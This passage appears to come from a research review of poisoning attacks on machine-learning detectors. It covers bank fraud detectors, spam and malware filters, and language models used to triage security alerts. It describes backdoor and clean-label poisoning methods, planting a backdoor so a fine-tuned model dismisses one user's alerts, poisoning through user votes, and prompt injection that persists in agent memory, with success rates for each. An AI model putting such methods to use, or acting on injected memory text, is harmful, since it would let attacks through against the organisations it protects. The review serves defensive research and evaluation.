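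The timing of the detections fits this explanation. In 34 of the 36 combinations of detector, plan and limited knowledge, the median detected fraud came within two weeks, before a detector on the two-week schedule had been retrained. The thief lost many of the victims at this stage and continued with the accounts where the disguise worked.

The 114 missed frauds were also few compared with the roughly 4,850 known frauds in the dataset, equal to little more than 2% of that number. Class weighting may have reduced their influence further. Ventura's random forest and logistic regression used balanced class weights, which compensate for the rarity of fraud by counting each fraud record roughly a hundred times as heavily as a genuine one. A missed fraud is labelled genuine, so it gets the low weight. If Paladini and colleagues' detectors used similar weights, the 114 missed frauds together had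 about as much influence as one correctly labelled fraud. They could still matter if they were concentrated where genuine payments are scarce, but the thief deliberately placed them among payments the victim would normally make.

Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall between retraining weekly and every two weeks, although more frequent retraining might be expected to help the thief if retraining on missed frauds caused most of the losses. The main exception was the neural network facing a thief with full knowledge, who stole between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, compared with €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks. Poisoning could explain this difference, but the thief also raised the amounts once per update, so the weekly schedule allowed twice as many increases. The same alternative explanation applies to Ventura's results with full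 knowledge, where weekly retraining also led to larger thefts.

Ventura's tests with no knowledge come closer to separating the two effects. In these tests, the thief updated the surrogate every week regardless of the bank's schedule, which should have kept the pace of the attack the same. Thieves who increased both the size and the number of their frauds stole more under the slower retraining schedule in ten of the 16 comparisons for domestic transfers, and less in the other six. So more frequent retraining gave the thief no consistent advantage, although each result averages only two runs, and both schedules fed missed frauds back into the model.

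The case for a large poisoning effect is therefore weak, but these results can't rule one out for particular models. A better experiment would repeat the same thefts against the same victims four times, changing only where the accepted frauds go: the training data, the customers' profiles, both or neither. The model would retrain on genuine payments in all four runs, so that concept drift affected them equally. The thief would also have to work from a fixed list of frauds. Otherwise, if thefts grew, it would be unclear whether the detector had become more tolerant or the thief had simply attempted larger frauds.

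### Why removing outliers failed

A common defence against poisoning is to discard unusual records before training. Paladini and colleagues tested two versions, one using an autoencoder and one using distances between similar records. Neither reduced the thefts consistently. The average theft by a thief without full knowledge ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher than with no defence.

The defence failed because the thief had chosen amounts and times that suited each victim, so the frauds looked much like the victim's own payments rather than outliers. A stricter filter would have discarded more genuine payments along with the frauds. Other defences look for records that make the model less accurate, but this attack may affect only a few customers, and the damage could take months to show up in overall accuracy.

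Paladini and colleagues attribute the swings in these results to the random choice of victims. If they are right, the swings also indicate how much chance affects the study's other figures. A difference of 30% or 40% between two settings may be due to chance, but the fivefold gap between the random forest and the support vector machine is too large to explain that way.

### Training on simulated frauds

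The researchers' defence trains the detector to recognise disguised frauds before a thief tries them. At each retraining, the bank first trains a preliminary model, then picks genuine payments at random and changes the details a thief would find hard to imitate, such as the recipient and the internet connection. It keeps the amount and the time. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account became a transfer of the same amount to a Spanish account from a different connection. The bank keeps the altered payments that the preliminary model fails to flag, labels them as frauds and trains the final model with them in place of the originals.

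This reduced the average theft in every group of tests, in most of them by more than half:

| Detector | Thief has no knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |

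With XGBoost, a thief with no knowledge stole only €1,330 on average. In one test, even a thief with an exact copy of the defended XGBoost model could not get any fraud through. Standard adversarial training, a method from image recognition that adds small calculated disturbances to the inputs, did much worse. On the neural network, it reduced thefts by 4% when the thief had partial knowledge and 6% with full knowledge, but increased them by 13% with no knowledge. This is probably because the disturbances do not resemble the changes a thief makes to a payment.

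The main drawback was that false alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. For a detector that flags 5% of genuine payments, that would add roughly 1,100 to 7,000 false alarms to the 8,500 or so it would already raise over the two months. A bank would have to weigh the extra work and annoyed customers against the benefit of catching a kind of theft that may be rare.

The active-learning detector was the exception. With this detector, thefts rose by 32% in one test, and by up to 39% with weekly retraining. This may be due to chance, since the results varied so much with the choice of victims. The effect may have been weak because half of the detector is an autoencoder, which learns without labels, so the labelled examples could directly improve only the other half.

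The defence worked mainly by catching the thief's first attempts. A thief who got past that stage could still increase the thefts quickly. In one set of tests with a defended support vector machine, the weekly theft grew by an average of 256%. Paladini and colleagues interpret such cases as a sign that the first accepted fraud had already poisoned the detector. But the defence had protected nearly 96% of the victims in those tests, so the average reflects only the one or two remaining accounts per simulation, which may have been the easiest to rob.

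The same team designed both the simulated frauds and the real attack, and based both on the same idea of how a thief behaves. The defence also needs to start from a clean set of payments. Paladini and colleagues suggest testing the defence against thieves who adapt to it. The tests with full knowledge partly do this, because the thief had a copy of the defended model, but the thief's basic strategy stayed the same.

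### What the simulated bank leaves out

The simulations assume that only the detector can expose a fraud, so no customer notices missing money and calls the bank. This seems less realistic as the thefts grow. The largest took €1,029,231 from 30 victims in two months, an average of more than €34,000 each. If a real customer complained, the bank would put the account on hold, which would stop further theft from it, and could correct the labels before the next retraining, which would remove the poison.

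The bank's data also contains no account balances, so the simulated thief never runs out of money to steal. This matters even more in Ventura's tests, where stealing €4.8 million from at most 15 customers means taking an average of at least €320,000 from each, which few people keep in a current account. The amounts are still useful for comparing detectors, but they are a poor forecast of a bank's losses.

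Other theses from Milan show that the results depend heavily on how the thief designs the frauds. Romeo, in *Improving poisoning attacks against banking fraud detection systems*, used a statistical method to generate frauds that took up to 84 times as much money as the existing approach, but the detectors were more likely to catch them. Biarese adapted methods that use the surrogate model's mathematics to calculate how to change a payment. Except when the thief had full knowledge, the resulting frauds took far less than those from methods that use only the surrogate's decisions, although they were more likely to pass. Biarese attributes the smaller thefts to a less precise surrogate. The Milan studies may also favour the thief, because Paladini and colleagues trained the surrogate on data from the same bank it was meant to imitate, and a thief with data from another bank might do worse.

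Private data makes these findings hard to check. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on financial AI in *When AI Meets Wall Street* and list manipulating repeated retraining as one way to shift credit and fraud models gradually. They warn that restricted access to financial data limits reproduction and that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks. For example, the missing baseline without retraining would be simple to run, but it requires the Italian bank's records.

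Paladini and colleagues describe no case in which criminals deliberately poisoned a real bank's detector. A bank could easily overlook such an attack, because the stored records would look like ordinary missed frauds and would not show whether the thief meant to influence the next model or just wanted the money.

The known frauds at the Italian bank were much larger than the simulated ones. Ventura reports that the bank listed 606 frauds against 96 customers in the 2014–15 data, averaging €21,320. In the 2023 simulations, thieves without full knowledge averaged between about €480 and €3,900 per accepted fraud. The thieves the bank knew about took large sums quickly rather than building up from small ones. But the list includes only frauds that someone noticed, and thieves who built up slowly would be the least likely to appear on it.

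## Malware and spam filters trained on what outsiders submit

A thief has to get a fraudulent payment past a bank before it can enter the bank's training data as genuine. Outsiders can more easily get data into the training sets of malware and spam filters. Antivirus companies train on files from shared collections that anyone can upload to, and email providers learn from reports by their users, some of whom are spammers. Experiments show that data submitted by outsiders can mislead a filter, but there is much less evidence that it has changed one in use.

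### Who supplies the files and the labels

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how outsiders' files usually end up in the training data for malware classifiers. People upload files to a platform such as VirusTotal, which scans each one with many antivirus engines. Security companies obtain the files and the engines' verdicts, sometimes add a smaller set of files they have checked themselves, and train a classifier on the result. They need tens to hundreds of millions of files, partly because harmless software is so varied.

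A person who uploads a file for malware scanning chooses the file but not its label. In EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows programs, a file counts as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it. An attacker who can't fool the engines has to use clean-label poisoning, in which every inserted example is correctly labeled. Spam filters trained on user reports are more exposed, because a user who clicks "not spam" supplies the label directly.

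### Ordinary words in spam

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues gave an early demonstration of poisoning with correctly labelled emails in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by sending it spam full of ordinary words. In their scenario, an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, on everyone's mail and correctly labels the attack emails as spam.

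SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

It then adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen and combines the most informative scores into one for the whole email. Suppose the training data holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a word appears in 2 of the spam emails and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which is a sign of legitimate mail. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. The score of a word a hundred times as common would rise only from 0.09 to 0.13. The attack therefore works mainly through rarer words, such as names and technical terms, and a long word list covers many of them.

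SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when attack emails made up 1% of its training messages. The attack was meant to make the filter so annoying that people would switch it off. However, the percentage of messages greatly understates how much of the training data the attacker supplied, because at 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

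A more selective attack tried to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The researchers sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 emails. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the expected email, the attack still changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, although the researchers tested only 20 targets.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects messages that reduce its accuracy too much. The defence caught every email from the word-list attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not detect emails aimed at a single future message, because their effect didn't show on the mail already in the inbox. The test used training sets of just 20 messages, where one email makes a large difference. In an inbox of 10,000, a patient attacker could send emails that each changed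 almost nothing.

### A pattern that comes to mean "harmless"

Most malware authors want a filter that lets their files through. Severi and colleagues showed how correctly labelled files can produce one. The attacker takes harmless programs, gives them all the same combination of features, and uploads them. Antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. If enough of them enter the training data, the classifier learns to treat that combination as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker can then add it to malware. The classifier still catches malware without the combination, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this backdoor.

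The researchers poisoned 1% of EMBER's training data, or 6,000 files, with a pattern of 8 of the 2,351 features. A classifier built from decision trees then caught less than 3% of the malware carrying the pattern, while its accuracy on other files changed by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network was harder to poison and needed a larger pattern.

That attacker could set features at will, which is impossible with a working program. The researchers' tool for altering real Windows files could control only 17 features. With that restriction and the same 6,000 files, the decision-tree classifier still caught 56–83% of the malware, depending on how the researchers chose the pattern. When they ran a sample of the altered programs in an isolated test environment, all the harmless ones kept their benign label, but only 61–66% of the malware still worked as intended.

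The most effective patterns were also the easiest to detect. One filter, which looks for records that stand apart from the rest, removed all 6,000 poisoned files along with about 11,000 harmless ones, and the classifier's detection rate rose back to 99%. A pattern that copied common combinations in harmless software was much harder to detect, and the same filter found only 204 of the 6,000 files. But the classifier still caught 83% of the malware carrying that pattern, so hiding the poison lost the attacker most of the benefit. The defender also had to know which features to check, because the filter worked only on the 32 most important ones and found about 1% of the poison when it used all of them.

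It's unclear how these results scale to a commercial classifier. For a company that trains on 10 million files, poisoning 1% would take 100,000 uploads, and the experiment added all the poison in a single training run rather than gradually.

### When the most unusual files retrain the classifier

Some operators add far fewer files at each update and choose them carefully, which could give an attacker more influence per file. They use a drift detector to score how much each new file differs from the training data. Berruz Chungata and colleagues used drift signals to decide when to retrain. In the setting studied by Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, the drift detector instead selects the files to retrain on:

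1. The classifier labels each new file, and the drift detector scores how unusual it is.
2. Analysts examine the most unusual files, up to 500 in most of the tests, and block any malware among them.
3. The operator adds the unusual files, with their correct labels, to the original training data, then retrains the classifier and the drift detector from scratch.

The attacker submits harmless programs containing a pattern unusual enough for the drift detector to select them, and the analysts correctly label them harmless. After the classifier is retrained on these files, the attacker adds the same pattern to malware. The malware has to pass the classifier and stay off the drift detector's list of most unusual files, so the pattern has to be unusual enough to be selected for training but must not make the malware stand out after retraining.

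The researchers used two datasets, Bodmas for Windows programs and Androzoo for Android apps. Their attacker knew 10% of the original training files and used them to train surrogate models. The attacker could only increase feature values, because adding something to a program is less likely to break it than removing something. In Bodmas, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features. The classifier was a small neural network. The researchers averaged every result over 30 runs.

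On Bodmas, with the largest modification allowed, inserting 100 files, about 0.3% of the training data, made the retrained classifier let through between 87% and 100% of the malware carrying the pattern, depending on the surrogate. Inserting 1,000 files raised the range to between 91% and 100%.

### The same modification with and without poisoning

The same modification worked at least as well without the 100 poisoned files. When the researchers added it to malware and tested the original classifier, between 96% and 100% of the malware got through.

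The table compares evasion with poisoning for each surrogate the attacker used to design the pattern. The first figure in each cell is the share of malware that passed the original classifier, and the second is the share that passed after retraining on poisoned data.

| Dataset and size of modification | Neural-network classifier as surrogate | Large autoencoder | Small autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
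| Bodmas, smallest | 77.7% → 85.5% | 79.1% → 82.1% | 78.5% → 73.7% |
| Bodmas, next smallest | 97.6% → 99.9% | 97.4% → 94.9% | 92.5% → 84.7% |
| Bodmas, largest | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 95.6% → 91.3% |
| Androzoo, smallest | 72.1% → 87.8% | 71.2% → 86.9% | 72.2% → 87.3% |
| Androzoo, largest | 98.9% → 99.98% | 94.9% → 99.6% | 95.4% → 99.7% |

The poisoned training data contained 1,000 inserted files for Bodmas and 4,000 for Androzoo. On Androzoo, poisoning helped every time, and by about 15 percentage points when the modification had to be small. On Bodmas, it helped with one surrogate, hurt with another and had mixed effects with the third.

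An attacker who can change a file freely therefore has little reason to poison this classifier. Evasion works immediately, while poisoning requires getting hundreds of files into the training data and waiting for an update. Poisoning is more attractive when large changes would break the malware or make it conspicuous, but the Bodmas results show that it can backfire.

The comparison leaves out one possible advantage of poisoning. The researchers tested evasion against the original classifier and poisoning against a retrained one, but they did not report how well the modified malware would evade a classifier retrained on ordinary new files. If ordinary retraining would have removed the weakness that evasion exploited, poisoning could help an attacker by preserving it, even where the table shows no gain.

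Some backdoors clearly depend on the poison. In one set of tests by Severi and colleagues, a neural network trained on clean data often mistook nearly all the harmless programs carrying certain patterns for malware. Those patterns could hardly have disguised malware before the network was trained on poisoned data. Yang, Lie and Papernot chose patterns that already made malware look harmless, so their backdoors depended less on the poison.

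### Why more poison sometimes helped less

The malware had to evade both the classifier and the drift detector. Against some drift detectors, inserting more poisoned files made the attack less successful overall.

This happened with detectors based on an autoencoder. One of them, CADE, compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures how far those numbers are from those of a typical harmless file and a typical malicious one. Training aims to place files of the same class close together, but the autoencoder must also rebuild each file accurately from its compressed form, which requires keeping different files apart.

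If the attacker inserts a few harmless programs with the pattern, the autoencoder can place them near the centre of the harmless group, and malware carrying the same pattern may land there too. If the attacker inserts a thousand, there isn't enough room near the centre to tell them all apart, so the autoencoder learns to put files with the pattern farther out. The attacker's malware then lands farther out as well, where it looks more unusual and is more likely to reach an analyst.

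Yang, Lie and Papernot support this explanation with measurements. On Bodmas, they tested an autoencoder that compressed each file to eight numbers, using patterns designed with the small surrogate autoencoder. When they increased the poison from 100 to 1,000 files, the average distance of the attacker's malware from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33. With 128 numbers instead of eight, the distance fell slightly. This difference is what one would expect if the cause were a shortage of space. The Androzoo results fit less well, because the distance grew by 39% in the larger autoencoder and only 5% in the smaller one. The size of the compressed form therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

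Larger modifications made malware more likely to pass the classifier, but they also produced feature values unlike anything in the training data, which CADE flagged as unusual. The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how clearly a file falls on one side of the boundary between harmless and malicious. A larger modification can push malware far into the harmless side, so Transcendent classes it as typical. An attacker therefore needs to know which drift detector the operator uses, or find a pattern that works against both.

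In all these tests, the researchers assumed that every file added at retraining was poison, so that they could isolate the effect of poisoning. An operator's list of unusual files would normally also include new malware and new legitimate software, leaving fewer places for the attacker's files. The new malware would be labelled as malicious, which might counteract the pattern. The experiment on Androzoo inserted 4,000 files at once. If analysts can examine 500 files a month, inserting that many would take eight months, even if every file they examined came from the attacker. A slower attack might be harder to notice, but the attacker would also have to keep the pattern useful through several updates of both models.

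### Files with the wrong label

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, question the assumption behind clean-label attacks that the attacker cannot influence the labels. Antivirus engines often look for short signatures, whereas learned classifiers tend to summarise much more of a file. A small change to a file can therefore reverse the engines' verdicts while barely altering the classifier's summary of it, and the classifier then learns from a wrong label.

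The researchers used 13 antivirus engines to imitate a labelling service and trained eight classifiers on its labels. On average, the classifiers misjudged 92% of the 60 files that the attack targeted. The poison for each target made up 0.06% of the training data, so attacking all 60 at once would need about 3.6% at that rate. The researchers then submitted altered files to the real VirusTotal. Altered harmless programs received enough malicious verdicts to exceed common labelling thresholds. Altered malware received substantially fewer malicious verdicts, but the researchers describe this as only a potential risk. The evidence is therefore stronger for making harmless programs look malicious. The study shows that altered files can change the labels, but it did not train a commercial classifier on these files, so the effect on a vendor's model remains untested.

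A small share of mislabeled samples in the training data can badly weaken a malware classifier. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, added mislabeled, disguised malware to a classifier's training data. When it made up 0.5% of the data, the share of disguised malware that got past the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) reported a smaller effect. When disguised malware labelled as harmless made up 2.85% of the training data, the share of malware caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. When the disguised malware was labelled correctly, performance stayed stable. This is compatible with the backdoor experiments, which relied on harmless programs rather than correctly labelled malware.

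Even the drop to 86.0% is less serious than it looks, because the model still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before. The share of harmless files flagged also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%. The main change was the alert threshold, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The researchers probably set it higher because the mislabelled malware looked like false alarms. An operator who lowered it again might recover most of the lost detections. Larger amounts of more heavily modified malware did much less harm, and the model still caught about 93% of malware.

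Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter that admits a file only if three separate models agree. It removed 95.6% of the most heavily modified poison but also rejected 15.5% of the clean data. They tested only one round of poisoning and left repeated rounds for future work.

A classifier that learns from its own predictions can mislabel its training data even without an attacker. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes how this "self-poisoning" affected DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector. In later tests with realistic proportions of malware, the detector's performance dropped suddenly and severely.

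### Reports from live filters

Google's account of Gmail is good evidence that criminals try to poison filters. Elie Bursztein, who worked on the company's defences against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he counted at least four large malicious attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

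Bursztein had direct access to the operator's data, and mass reports of obvious spam are hard to explain as honest mistakes. However, Bursztein describes attempts and does not say that Gmail's filter began to pass more spam. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so changing one part would not necessarily have changed the final decision. The four attempts stood out because they were large. Smaller numbers of false reports spread over many months would be harder to see, so we cannot tell from this account how common gradual attacks are.

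A case known as "VirusTotal Poisoning" is weaker evidence. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies it as a real incident from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to turn one sample into many variants and uploaded them within a short time. Several antivirus vendors began to classify the variants as that ransomware, though most of the variants would not run.

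According to the catalogue, the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family. The data may have been poisoned, but the entry cites no references and gives no measurements of any model before and after. It also doesn't identify the uploader or a motive, and someone testing the rewriting program could have left the same traces. It is also unclear whether the labels were harmful, since a broken copy of ransomware still resembles ransomware more than it resembles ordinary software.

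The evidence is stronger that manipulated uploads have changed antivirus products' verdicts, though not necessarily through machine learning. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, causing several vendors' products, including its own, to flag harmless files. Leading vendors met privately about the problem in October 2013. Kaspersky Lab made its statement after Reuters reported claims by anonymous former employees that the company had tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files, which its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, denied. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted malware intelligence from others.

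These accounts disagree about who was responsible, but they support the view that vendors relied on one another's verdicts and that false verdicts could spread. They don't show that anyone poisoned a learned model. A product that copies a rival's false verdict into a list of known malware will flag a harmless file without any retraining, and the vendor can fix the error by deleting the entry. It is also uncertain whether attacks caused particular errors. Microsoft's director of antimalware research recalled that in March 2013 many customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer code. But security executives told Reuters that the damage from such attacks was hard to assess, because antivirus software produces false positives for many reasons and vendors often catch them after only a few customers are affected.

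## Language models that sort security alerts

Malware scanners, email filters and network monitors send their alerts to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones need a response. The analysts usually receive more alerts than they can examine, so large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do part of this sorting, which security teams call triage. An attacker who corrupts the language model can make it dismiss the alerts a detector raises, and so doesn't need to fool the detector.

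### From alert to closed case

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests triage agents, which are language models that can use software tools. Each agent starts from one alert, searches the organisation's stored logs for evidence and decides whether to pass the alert on. Microsoft sells an agent that also resolves false alarms by itself and explains its verdicts in words and diagrams.

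A general-purpose model lacks information about which servers matter to an organisation and which odd-looking programs its staff use every day. In *REFINE* (2026), Chen, Long and Wang tested a way to supply this information, using alerts from a large company's security centre. Their system compiles a written guide from analysts' recent decisions, and the language model reads it before judging each alert. For one type of alert, which flags possible password theft, the model agreed with the analysts on 22% of 100 alerts without the guide and 91% with it.

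On 150 later alerts of the same type, agreement was only 54% with the guide and 55% without it. However, the model escalated every real threat when it had the guide and missed 17% of them when it didn't. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier period. With this much concept drift, the guide needs regular updates.

Survey estimates of how common these tools are vary. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of 444 security professionals used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations have generative AI among their security tools, but warns that some respondents may have confused different types of AI. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity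 Tool*, cites research by the security company Flashpoint that found only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI.

The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. An analyst who occasionally pastes an alert into a chatbot uses AI, but the team has hardly deployed it. None of these figures shows how many teams let a language model close alerts on its own. There is also little research on how the tools perform in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies, 20 of them on generative AI. Only two of those 20 took place in production or in the field, and few studies of any kind tested the tools against an attacker.

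### Four routes to a lasting effect

An attacker's input can affect a triage model's later decisions in four ways, which differ in what they change and how an operator can undo the change.

| Route | What changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on past cases) | The model's parameters | Restore an earlier version or retrain without the bad cases |
| Ratings by users or analysts | Parameters, if the developer trains on the ratings; stored text, if the system saves them as guidance | Restore or retrain the model, or correct the guidance |
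| Reference documents that the model looks up | Stored text | Remove the document and any copies in the search index |
| Memory that an agent saves between tasks | Stored text | Delete the entry and anything the agent later wrote because of it |

Changing stored text resembles shifting a customer's profile, except that a shared guide or memory can affect the verdict on anybody's alerts.

The guides in *REFINE* are stored as text of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an operator can read and correct them, which is impossible with a model's parameters. The guides can still contain errors introduced by an attacker. The system accepts a guide only if the model, using it, forwards every threat in a sample of 100 recent alerts. For two of the four alert types, that sample contained only eight or nine threats. If an analyst had wrongly marked one of them as harmless, the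 rule would not have required the model to forward it. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has manipulated the data or labels.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. If the system saves nothing, the effect ends with the session, much as evasion leaves a detector unchanged. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies a delayed version, in which the attacker's text gets into the agent's memory and takes effect in a later session. A single-session injection against a triage agent could also have a lasting effect if the agent wrongly closes an alert and the team later fine-tunes on closed cases.

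### One hundred mislabelled alerts

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), by Karlsen and Eilertsen, is the most direct test of alert triage by a poisoned model. In their imagined scenario, a team protecting critical infrastructure downloads a fine-tuned model because it scored well on a benchmark, unaware that somebody has trained it to dismiss every alert about one user.

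Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to label short synthetic alerts about suspicious programs as harmless or malicious. The ordinary data contained 850 harmless and 150 malicious alerts. They added 100 malicious alerts about the chosen user, all labelled harmless, which made up 9% of the combined data. They kept another 100 malicious alerts about that user for testing.

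| Version of the model | Llama: accuracy on ordinary alerts | Llama: chosen user's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen: accuracy on ordinary alerts | Qwen: chosen user's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoning created a perfect backdoor in models that otherwise seemed much improved. But a model that labelled every alert harmless would also have dismissed all of the chosen user's alerts, and it would have scored about 85% on the ordinary data, where 85% of the alerts were harmless.

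The exact scores make this explanation more likely. The untuned Qwen model, which apparently called nearly everything malicious, scored 17.3%, and both poisoned models scored 82.7%. These two scores add up to 100%, as two scores did for the smart-home classifiers, so the poisoned models may have dismissed everyone's alerts. If they did, a team would soon notice that nothing was getting through. The number of malicious alerts about other users that the models missed would settle the question, but the study doesn't report it.

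Karlsen and Eilertsen propose considering the provider's reputation, being especially sceptical of fine-tuned models, and assessing the risks before letting any model make automated decisions. They did not test these precautions, and they warn that ordinary evaluations may miss even a strong bias. They acknowledge that real security logs are far more varied than their synthetic alerts.

In their scenario, the attacker controls the labels and supplies the finished model. Poisoning a team that fine-tunes on its own cases would be harder, because analysts would have to wrongly close many malicious alerts about the same user. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) notes that researchers have planted backdoors with only 250 documents in a model's original training data. Anyone can publish such documents, so the low number doesn't imply that an attack would be easy when only analysts can close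 cases.

### Votes from an ordinary user

Chatbot developers also train on ratings from the public. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one user could exploit this using only questions and up or down votes. The attacker asks questions worded so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes that answer and downvotes the correct one. The developer later trains the model to favour highly rated answers.

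The main experiments used Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 rated answers, of which the attacker supplied 10%. After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. The share of false choices rose from 5% to 51% with one version of the attack and to 65% with another. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

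Guessing would be wrong half the time on these two-option questions, so the 51% result means the model had stopped favouring the true answer but did not clearly favour the false one. The attack was also much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 rated answers, up to 40% of them poisoned, the false claims about the animal and the news did not carry over to open-ended answers. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming was an exception. With the original 10% poisoning, the model wrote the unsafe code in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new false fact.

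The training method mattered too. When the researchers trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead of single votes, they reported an effect of only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the main results, which seems too generous. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found similar limits with the same method. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, a backdoor worked 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their answers to new questions.

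These weak open-ended results are less reassuring for alert triage than for chatbots, because a triage model has to choose between "harmless" and "malicious", which resembles answering a two-option question. A model that writes out its reasoning first may behave differently.

Honest ratings did little to counteract the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, by contrast, every honest point pulled the average back. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't oppose the false claim. If they are right, a security team's protection would come from correct verdicts on similar alerts rather than from a large number of verdicts overall.

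An outsider usually can't rate a security team's alerts, so an attacker would need an analyst's account or a way to influence honest analysts. Microsoft's triage agent learns only from feedback that an analyst has explicitly given and the organisation has approved, and only for email and collaboration alerts. According to Microsoft's list of permissions, only a security administrator can reject feedback. To influence honest analysts, an attacker could send many harmless emails that share an unusual feature, so that analysts correctly mark them as false alarms. This would be clean-label poisoning, like uploading harmless programs to a malware collection, but neither feedback experiment tested it.

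### What an agent remembers

An attacker can influence an agent without any training if the agent saves notes between tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one malicious message still influenced an agent in later sessions. Its agents handled office work, travel, banking and team chat rather than security alerts. In most tests, the researchers added the attacker's text to something the agent read in its first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks without interfering further.

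They compared five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. The first three columns of figures below are for a basic attack, and the fourth is for a version that another language model refined for each memory system. The last column is from a harder test, with a mixture of tasks and a memory that already held about 48 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Text saved | Text retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined attack | Later tasks affected, mixed tasks and full memory |
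|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Attackers could easily get their text saved, but getting the agent to act on it was much harder. Graphiti stored nearly every attack, but its search returns short facts rather than whole conversations, so the agent often didn't see the attacker's text. In the harder test, where harmless memories competed with malicious ones for retrieval, the attack on Memora affected only 5% of later tasks. Because each run included many tasks, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

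These results support an objection to how earlier research tested such attacks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an attack that reportedly got its text into memory more than 95% of the time and usually achieved its aim more than 70% of the time, but notes that researchers had tested it largely in idealised or controlled settings. An agent that has been working for months should have far more harmless memories than one in a fresh experiment.

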